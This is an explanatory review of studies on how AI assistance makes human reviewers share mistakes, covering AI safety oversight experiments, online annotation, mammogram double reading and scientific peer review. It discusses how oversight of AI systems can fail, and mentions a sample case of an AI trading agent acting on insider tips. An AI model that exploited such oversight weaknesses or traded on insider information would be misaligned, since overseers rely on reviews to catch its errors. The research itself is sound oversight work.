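AI developers rely on people to check what their systems produce. A reviewer might judge whether a chatbot's claim is false, whether its advice is biased, or whether an AI agent handling a company's invoices has sent money to the wrong account without reporting it. Developers use these judgements to train and test their models. As the outputs grow longer and harder to check, researchers are trying out AI assistants to help the reviewers.

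Mistakes that reviewers share with an assistant are especially harmful in safety review. If a developer trains a model on verdicts that repeat the assistant's mistakes, the training can reward the behaviour that the reviewers should have caught. The assistant may also be weakest where reviewers most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor.

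Shi, Christ and colleagues tested such assistance in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Reviewers decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each question unaided, three others judged it with one form of assistance, and another three with a second form. Each group of three was treated as a committee, and its most common answer was the committee's verdict.

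The two forms of assistance worked as follows:

- Candidate answers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, proposed up to three answers with a short rationale for each. The reviewer saw them in random order, without the model's confidence, and chose a final answer.
- Subtasks: Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the reviewer could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the reviewer to check.

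### Opportunity and risk

Overall accuracy barely moved. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of questions, committees with candidate answers on 61.7%, and committees with subtasks on 64.5%.

Shi and colleagues also compared each committee's verdict with the answer the model gave on its own. Let H be 1 when the committee is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let A be the same for the model. They define

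opportunity = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

risk = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

Opportunity is the share of all questions on which the committee could correct the model. Risk is the share on which accepting the committee's verdict would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a developer could always tell whether to believe the model or the committee, the combined accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. The improvement over the more accurate of the two would equal the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

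In the table, the whole-number percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Unaided, compared with Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right when the model is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Committee right when the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7% | 13.2% | 8% |
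| Risk | 15.5% | 11% | 14.2% | 7% |
| Both wrong | 22% | 28% | 23% | 29% |

With assistance, committees followed the models more closely both when the models were right and when they were wrong, so the totals hardly changed. But a developer who wants people to catch the model's errors lost more than a third of the possible corrections. Excess joint error, the overlap between the committees' and models' mistakes beyond what accuracy alone would explain, also rose from about 9 percentage points to 14 for Sonnet and from about 10 to 16 for Gemini.

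These figures compare people with a model, and Shi and colleagues do not report how often reviewers in the same condition agreed with one another. We can still infer a minimum for how often reviewers were wrong together, because a committee of three can be wrong only if at least two of its members are. When Sonnet was wrong, two or more reviewers were also wrong at least 63% of the time without help and at least 79% with its candidate answers. For Gemini and the subtasks, the minimums are 64% and 78%.

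The unaided figures could be a little too low. If three reviewers give three different answers, the tie-break may pick the only correct one, and the committee counts as right although two members were wrong. This can't happen on questions with two possible answers, which make up at least half the set, so it probably explains little of the gap. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions, while the AI in the hip-fracture study was wrong in ten cases.

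### How reviewers came to share mistakes

Offering alternatives did little to protect reviewers from a wrong first choice by Sonnet. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, reviewers who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its rationale may have persuaded them, or they may have found the same answer plausible for their own reasons.

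The subtask method was meant to give people the parts the model was unsure about. But on CulturalBench, a dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so reviewers were mostly checking its work.

Shi and colleagues describe a question about an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and then told its manager about the tips. The reference answer was that the agent's report was not deceptive, and all three unaided reviewers gave the same answer. All three reviewers who saw candidate answers said the report was deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided reviewers. They seem to have followed the advice despite doubting it.

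In another example, AI assistance led reviewers to different wrong answers. They had to identify a Danish film director from a chain of birth years. Gemini had the correct answer, but the subtask method showed only its intermediate steps, and each reviewer started from a different pre-filled fact. All three reviewers named different directors, and all were wrong. Counting matching answers would show no agreement here, although counting joint errors would show that every reviewer failed. Shi and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate how assistance can mislead reviewers, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

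The effects also varied by task. Both forms of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. Assisted reviewers were apparently more willing to let the robot proceed, and approving an unsafe plan is a more dangerous error than rejecting a safe one.

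### How far to trust the comparison

Within each dataset, each person worked in only one condition, so the study was not a crossover. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that people were randomly assigned to them, so they treat the differences as observational. The reviewers were paid members of the public rather than experts, who might resist bad advice better or have more varied knowledge to lose.

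Some tasks also had very few participants. Eleven people made all 1,920 unaided judgements about the household robot, while 21 people worked on the same questions with candidate answers and 43 with subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the eleven could explain much of the fall on unsafe plans. The published error bars for the committees understate this uncertainty because they reflect variation between questions but not between people.

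"Model wrong" also refers to the model's answer in a separate test, which may differ from the advice reviewers saw. For CulturalBench and a set of factual questions called FACTS, the models could search the web in that test, but the reviewers' assistants could not. Accuracy on FACTS fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, probably because the assistant had much less information than the model used for comparison. Some reviewers who followed bad advice on FACTS would count as wrong on questions the model got right, so the table may understate how closely people followed the advice.

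The main result is still hard to dismiss. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell by about 15 points for both forms of assistance, with two different models. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose. A difference in skill between the groups would more likely have moved accuracy in the same direction on both sets of questions.

### What voting adds once reviewers have help

If assistance makes reviewers' mistakes more alike, a committee should have less of an advantage over its members. Shi and colleagues publish individual and committee accuracy for each dataset on the 3,163 questions they held back for testing. Weighting the datasets by their number of questions gives these averages:

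| | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 58.9% | 64.6% | 5.7 points |
| Candidate answers | 60.8% | 63.3% | 2.5 points |
| Subtasks | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |

Individuals given candidate answers were about two points more accurate than unaided individuals, but committees made up of them were about one point less accurate than unaided committees. The three-reader model predicts this pattern when the advice is only slightly more accurate than the people who receive it.

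Most of the difference comes from CulturalBench, though, where each question requires four true-or-false judgements and so gives people several chances to make a mistake. Voting raised accuracy on that dataset from 60.2% to 71.0% without assistance, and from 66.9% to 71.6% with candidate answers. The assistance may have removed careless errors that voting would have removed anyway. In that case, the smaller gain from voting would reflect less random scatter and would not be much of a loss. Across the other seven datasets combined, voting added about 2.4 points without assistance, 1 point with candidate answers and 2 points with subtasks. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

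Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was least confident, they showed reviewers its two most likely answers with explanations. On the 122 test questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The accuracy of majority votes rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Voting therefore added 6.8 points to individual accuracy without the suggestions and 0.2 points with them. That difference amounts to about eight questions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

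Xu and colleagues call the result over-reliance, because the suggestions helped by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. That seems too harsh, because reviewers did no worse with suggestions on the questions the model got wrong. There is therefore no sign that the suggestions led them to abandon correct answers. Voting may instead have lost its value because the suggestions helped everyone on the same questions, while everyone still struggled with the others.

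The same paper reports a worse failure in an earlier version of the subtask method, in which GPT-5-mini split up each question, collected the reviewer's answers and combined them into a final verdict. On 17 test questions about deception, the verdict was wrong every time, although unaided committees got nine right and the model alone got 14 right. The model's subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Researchers who looked for shared errors only in cases the model alone got wrong would miss most of these, because the fault was in how the model framed the task. Shi and colleagues later changed the method so that the model's output includes the overall aim and the reason each subtask matters.

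### Would a different assistant for each reviewer help?

One way to preserve variety is to give each reviewer a different AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, the error correlation between Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and an unaided committee. The models' errors therefore overlapped more with each other than with people's, although part of both correlations must come from questions that are hard for everyone. Separate assistants would probably restore some independence, but far less than in the three-reader model, where different AIs make unrelated mistakes.

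For the same reason, unaided people can be useful even when they are less accurate than a second model. The unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

Those corrections are difficult to use because a developer has to know when to trust the people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions in each case, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, whereas a perfect rule would have gained more than ten points.

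### Seven votes against three

Shi and colleagues also report a mistake that initially reversed the apparent effect of assistance. They had collected some human judgements before building their rating website, and these had no label for assistance, so the software counted them as unaided. As a result, unaided committees on FACTS averaged 7.26 judgements per question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted committees, and looked better partly because more people were voting.

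If reviewers are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, a committee of seven is nine percentage points more accurate than a committee of three, whether or not assistance has any effect. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by removing the older judgements. This changed the size of the difference on the FACTS test questions, but unaided committees still did better than assisted ones.

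A second imbalance, harder to spot, arose on CulturalBench, where the software accepted only answers typed in a particular format and silently discarded the rest. It discarded 25.8% of the unaided judgements but only 0.08% of those made with subtasks, because the assisted screen made people use the right format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. Researchers who compare committees should therefore count the valid votes per question in each condition, not just the people they recruited.

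### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

AI can assist reviewers without giving them an answer to copy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people on Prolific to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study's AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority votes were right 71.3% of the time.

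The researchers then tested ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 people, and varied how much of the fact-checker's work people could see. The table gives the main results for the 280 difficult sentences, compared with unaided individuals.

| What reviewers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% right, up from 71.3% | 64.0% right, against 61.5% (no clear change) |
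| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% right | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The quotations were the only help that clearly improved overall accuracy. The full output helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong. Reviewers with only the quotations had to reach a conclusion themselves. The quotations may also have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, in which case those reviewers were not resisting bad advice.

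Reviewers can still make the same mistake if the AI shows them all a misleading quotation, much like the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, who all see the same misleading evidence. But majority voting still improved accuracy in a later round in which everyone saw the quotations. On the same 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. With roughly five votes per sentence, majority votes would have been right about 90% of the time if reviewers' mistakes had been fully independent. Jain and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers made the same mistake, so the gain from voting is only indirect evidence that their errors still differed.

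The researchers then used the AI's verdict where it was confident and the reviewers' majority vote elsewhere. Combined accuracy was 91.3% when reviewers saw the quotations, up from 89.3% when they worked unaided. This comparison favours the quotations because the unaided votes came from the first round and the assisted ones from a later round, when many people had practised. Combined accuracy was 90.3% with unaided votes from a final round, so practice could explain about half of the gain.

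Reviewers also benefited less from the assistant as they gained practice. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly in the final round, up from 75.1% in the first, and the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult ones. Showing the full output with the AI's confidence now made reviewers significantly less accurate. Many of them could have used the assistant in earlier rounds, so they may have learned some of their unaided skill from it. A developer who tested an assistant on newcomers could therefore misjudge how it would affect an experienced team.

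Rishub Jain helped lead all three of these projects, and the later two share other members, so their results should not count as independent replications.

### When there is no settled right answer

Some reviews have no reference standard. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online annotators to tag excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 tags such as mistrust or stress. Some worked unaided, while separate groups saw tags suggested by a language model, either listed below the text or already highlighted on the screen. The whole experiment, which included a second set of conversations, involved 410 annotators.

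Without help, a majority of the five annotators applied 40% of the tags GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, a majority applied between 81% and 87%. All five applied a suggested tag in 8% of cases without help and in 38% when the tags were already highlighted. These percentages cover only tags the model suggested, so they do not measure overall agreement between annotators. The annotators also felt more confident with the suggestions, but they did not work faster.

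The suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided majorities found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made data the rarest personal motive. With listed suggestions from GPT-4, majorities found 19, which tied data for second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several people the same suggestions inevitably raises their measured agreement. High agreement, which researchers often take as a sign of reliable labels, is then good evidence of reliability only if the model applies the categories better than people do. That is hard to establish when reasonable people disagree about what "mistrust" covers.

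The problem gets worse if developers then use the labels as a reference standard. Against the majority labels of unaided reviewers, GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The same tags scored 0.79 against the majority labels of reviewers who had seen its suggestions, because those labels had moved towards GPT-4's. If a later study of shared errors used the assisted labels as its standard, some of GPT-4's mistakes would count as correct, and reviewers who repeated them would look accurate.

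Content moderators face similar decisions when they judge whether a post is hateful or merely rude, so this experiment is a rough guide to how shared suggestions might affect them. It is a weaker guide to industrial hazard analysis or to deciding whether a drug caused a patient's reaction, because specialists do that work and all the studies in this section used people recruited online without regard to expertise.

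The tagging data could also help separate the effect of sharing an AI from the effect of using any AI. One group saw suggestions from GPT-4 and another from Llama, an open model from Meta, for the same 200 excerpts and in the same format. Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could compare pairs of annotators who shared a model with pairs who used different ones. The difference may be modest, because the two models' own tags matched each other (F1 score of 0.62) better than either matched the majority tags of unaided annotators.

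## Double reading of mammograms and scientific peer review

Double reading of mammograms and peer review of scientific papers both depend on specialists judging the same case separately, and some specialists in both fields now use AI. How much a shared mistake matters depends partly on how their judgements are combined.

### Settling disagreements in breast screening

Instead of using a discussion or a third reader, a programme can recall any woman whom either reader flags. None of these rules helps when both readers miss a cancer, because each applies only if at least one reader flags the image.

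The effect of shared false alarms on recalls depends on how the screening programme handles disagreements between readers. Suppose two readers each wrongly flag 50 healthy women. If one flag is enough for a recall, the programme recalls 100 women when the readers flag different ones and only 50 when they flag the same ones. If a third reader settles disagreements, shared false alarms can lead to more recalls. The programme recalls all 50 women when both readers flag the same ones, but when they flag different ones, the third reader reviews all 100 and might clear most of them.

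### Two readers and one AI

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) helps answer whether a second reader adds less when both readers use the same AI. In the study, 26 radiologists in Italy read mammograms from 150 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They first read the images unaided. At least 15 days later, they read them again with a commercial AI's scores on screen, plus marks wherever the AI put the chance of cancer at 10% or more.

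The researchers then simulated double reading by pairing the unaided readings in all 325 possible ways and counting a flag from either radiologist as a recall. They also paired each unaided radiologist with the AI, counting its reading as a separate vote. The table gives their percentages as average counts. They treated each breast as a separate case, 30 with cancer and 270 without.

| Who reads | Cancers caught, of 30 | False alarms, of 270 |
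|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 20.8 | 25 |
| The AI alone | 25.0 | 29 |
| One radiologist using the AI | 25.4 | 22 |
| Two radiologists without AI | 26.2 | 43 |
| One radiologist and the AI, voting separately | 27.5 | 46 |

One radiologist using the AI caught almost as many cancers as two working without it and raised about half as many false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to the pairs, because a discussion or a third reader would have cleared some of their false alarms. Practice may also have helped the radiologists in the second session.

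The simulation leaves out pairs of radiologists who both use the AI, although Brancato and colleagues have the readings needed to add them. Without AI, the second radiologist raised the share of cancers caught by 18.2 percentage points, from 69.2% to 87.4%. With AI, one radiologist already caught 84.5%, so a second could add at most 15.5 points. The second radiologist would therefore add less with AI even if the two never missed the same cancer, because fewer cancers are left to find.

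Shared mistakes could reduce the gain further, depending on what happens to the five cancers the AI missed. Unaided radiologists caught about half of them on average, since adding a radiologist's vote to the AI's raised the total from 25 to 27.5. When radiologists used the AI, they saw a low score and no marks on these five. Their average total of 25.4 fits two quite different outcomes:

| | They still catch half of the five | They catch only one of the five |
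|---|---|---|
| One radiologist using the AI | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Two radiologists using the AI | about 95% | about 89% |
| Gain from the second radiologist | about 11 points | about 5 points |

These estimates assume that the two radiologists' misses are unrelated, both among the cancers the AI caught and among those it missed. Under the same assumption, two unaided radiologists would catch 90% of cancers, slightly more than the 87.4% they actually caught, so both estimates are probably a bit high. In the worse case, two radiologists using the AI would catch fewer cancers than one unaided radiologist and the AI reading separately, which together caught 91.8%.

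The worse case seems more likely, but this is only a guess based on a small mammography experiment that AuntMinnie reported. Readers in that experiment caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used the AI than when they read without it. Brancato and colleagues could check whether the worse case holds for their own readers by pairing the AI-assisted readings as they paired the unaided ones.

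They do report that the AI made radiologists' overall results more uniform. The standard deviation of the share of cancers caught fell from 15.6 points to 8.1, and the weaker half gained 23 points, against 7.4 for the stronger half. Part of that difference is probably because some radiologists in the weaker half had a bad first session. More uniform totals are also compatible with either column of the table above, because two radiologists can each catch 25 cancers and miss different ones.

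Brancato and colleagues also cite a prospective study of more than 55,000 women, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI acted as the second reader, so the result supports having AI read mammograms separately, but it doesn't show how two radiologists would do if both saw the AI's output.

### Why fewer disagreements could be good or bad news

A screening programme that introduces AI can easily count how often its readers disagree, or how many images go to a consensus meeting. A fall in either number saves time, but it is much harder to tell whether the fall is good for the women being screened.

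If two readers each miss 200 of the same 1,000 cancers and their misses are unrelated, 40 cancers are missed by both and the readers disagree about 320. If they disagree about only 160 with AI assistance, each reader may now miss only 88 cancers, with 8 missed by both, or each may still miss 200, with 120 missed by both. The programme holds the same number of meetings in either case, but it has no chance of catching the cancers that both readers miss, and there are 112 more of these in the second case.

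The number of disagreements can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the English records that Quinn and colleagues analysed, readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at first screens and 2.8% at later ones. If the share of first screens fell from 25% to 15%, the overall rate would drop from 3.7% to 3.3% even if every reader worked as before. New staff, new X-ray machines or a campaign to reduce recalls could have a similar effect, and a programme may well make several of these changes in the year it installs the AI.

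AI can also change which women's mammograms get two readers. If a programme uses the AI's score to send low-risk images to a single reader, the images left for double reading will be harder, and readers may disagree about a larger share of them. Figures from before and after AI was introduced are therefore hard to interpret unless the programme states whether both readers saw the AI's output, only one did, or the AI replaced a reader.

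Random assignment would deal with most of this. For each batch of mammograms, the programme could decide at random whether both readers, only one or neither sees the AI's output. It would run the AI on every image, even when the readers don't see the output, so that it could later identify the cancers the AI had missed in each group. It would also have to wait for complete results, since a cancer that both readers miss is found only through symptoms or at a later screen.

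Such a trial would be large, but not unusually large for screening. About 1.7% of the women in the English records had a cancer diagnosis by the next screen. If the AI missed a sixth of these cancers, as it did in the Italian test set, each group of 100,000 women would include nearly 300 with cancers that the AI had missed.

### Scores and criticisms in peer review

Peer review has no equivalent of a biopsy against which to check a reviewer's judgement. A reviewer can be plainly wrong about whether a paper contains a certain experiment, but whether the work is important enough to publish is partly a matter of opinion. Several reviewers each write comments and often give a score. An editor, or an area chair at an AI conference, then makes or recommends the decision.

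In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS measured how much that decision depends on the choice of reviewers by having two committees separately review about a tenth of its submissions. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

Shared AI advice could improve peer reviewers' scores but make their criticisms less useful. More consistent scores might make decisions fairer to authors. Criticisms are more like flags on a mammogram when one flag is enough, because a single reviewer who spots a fatal error can alert the editor. If every reviewer raises the points that an AI suggested, the scores may look more reliable while the editor learns of fewer flaws.

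### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on all 28,028 reviews from the 2024 conference. They estimated the detector's false alarms from reviews written before ChatGPT and subtracted them. They concluded that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, a minimum because the detector misses some. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* used a different method on reviews from four AI conferences, including ICLR 2024, and estimated that AI might have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

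Scores in AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. This shift is small, but it could matter for papers near the acceptance threshold, where the acceptance rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for papers with one AI-assisted review than for similar papers with none.

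Russo Latona and colleagues interpret these differences as effects of AI assistance. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. Reviewers who use a chatbot may be busier or less sure of the subject than their colleagues, and might have given higher scores without it. The detector also can't show whether a reviewer used AI to polish their English or to write the whole review.

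Higher scores are not necessarily more similar. The AI-assisted scores were higher whatever score another human reviewer had given, which looks more like leniency than a pull towards the middle of the scale. Such a pull would raise scores for weak papers and lower them for strong ones. There may be some pull towards the middle for the weakest papers, since the gap was 0.45 points when the other reviewer had given the lowest possible score, but the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.78.

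The same public reviews would allow a more direct test. Based on the paper's counts, roughly 1,000 submissions had two or more reviews that the detector classed as AI-assisted. A researcher could check whether the scores in those reviews agreed more closely than those in human reviews of comparable papers. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because two reviewers may have used different chatbots or used them for different things.

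### When AI writes the review

By ICLR 2026, another detector classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues compared the wording and content of these reviews with the rest, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews. The difference is small, and because the reviews were of different papers, it may reflect stock phrases more than shared judgements.

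Baumann and colleagues also ran a more relevant simulation, in which AI systems wrote new reviews of 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's own reviews. Stock phrases probably contributed here too, but the difference grew when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

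Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores at the actual conference predicted acceptance better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did. This is weak evidence that the human reviewers judged better, because the people deciding on acceptance had the human scores in front of them.

Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI reviewers, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper matched 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. Since the three models come from different companies, giving each reviewer a different AI might not restore much variety.

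The sevenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8. Reviewers limited to five points will tend to choose the most important ones, which makes their reviews more alike. A more useful measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that a second reviewer repeats. For two humans, it was about 26%. For two AI reviewers, the published averages imply between 60% and 90%, depending on how often one criticism matches several in the other review. By this measure, the overlap between AI reviewers is roughly two and a half to three and a half times the overlap between humans.

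A single AI reviewer on a panel of humans seems much less of a problem. It repeated 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as another human would, and no human had made about a quarter of its own criticisms. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI should therefore reduce variety only a little, whereas a second or third AI would mostly repeat the first. The replacement need not lower the quality of the criticisms either. The scientists judged 60.0% of the OpenAI-based reviewer's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human.

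But these results are about AI systems that review papers by themselves. An expert who writes a review with an AI's help might copy its list of criticisms, add her own, or use the AI only to check a draft. The criticisms of two such experts could overlap as little as those of two unaided humans or as much as those of two AIs, and these results don't show which.

### Four people, one AI critique

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tested something closer to assistance. They chose one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 and had ChatGPT write a critique of it without a score. Four recruited researchers read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from five points to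 one.

The four people's similar scores are consistent with homogenisation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored them all near the borderline. But they chose this paper partly because its original reviewers had disagreed so much, so almost any new group of four would probably have disagreed less. Nobody scored the paper without the critique for comparison.

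The two groups also differed in other ways. Three of the four recruits worked on AI security, so they may already have shared a point of view. Two of the four never opened the paper. The original reviewers' scores come from after the authors had replied to their comments, while the recruits saw no reply. A single paper is not enough to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the critique.

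When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If the critique did bring the four recruits' scores closer together, they converged on a lower score than the AI's, which suggests that the recruits weren't simply guessing its verdict. An assistant that offers no verdict might still make people agree by drawing their attention to particular strengths and weaknesses.

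### ICLR's randomised trial of feedback

ICLR tested a lighter form of help at its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial covering 44,831 reviews, about half of them randomly selected for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted her review, the system could send her private comments asking her to make a vague criticism more specific, pointing to a passage that answered her question, or objecting to a rude remark. The system did not see her scores, and its designers did not intend it to suggest new criticisms.

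Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised text in 89 of 100 examples where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions.

The feedback did not significantly affect the average change in scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

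Scores could have converged without changing the average if harsh reviewers raised theirs and generous ones lowered theirs. Any such effect was probably small, because the feedback seems to have led few reviewers to reconsider their scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback edited a score, compared with 7.5% of those without.

The effect on the written criticisms could be larger. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on image classification. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added both word for word. A colleague who made the same complaint about that paper might have received the same two questions. Each reviewer would still have had to notice the gap on her own first, which would not be the case if the AI gave everyone the same critique at the start.

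The trial's organisers could also test directly whether scores became more alike. Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. The organisers could compare how much reviewers' scores for the same paper differed in the "none" and "all" groups. With nearly 4,000 papers in each group, they should be able to detect a change of about 5% in the variance of those scores.
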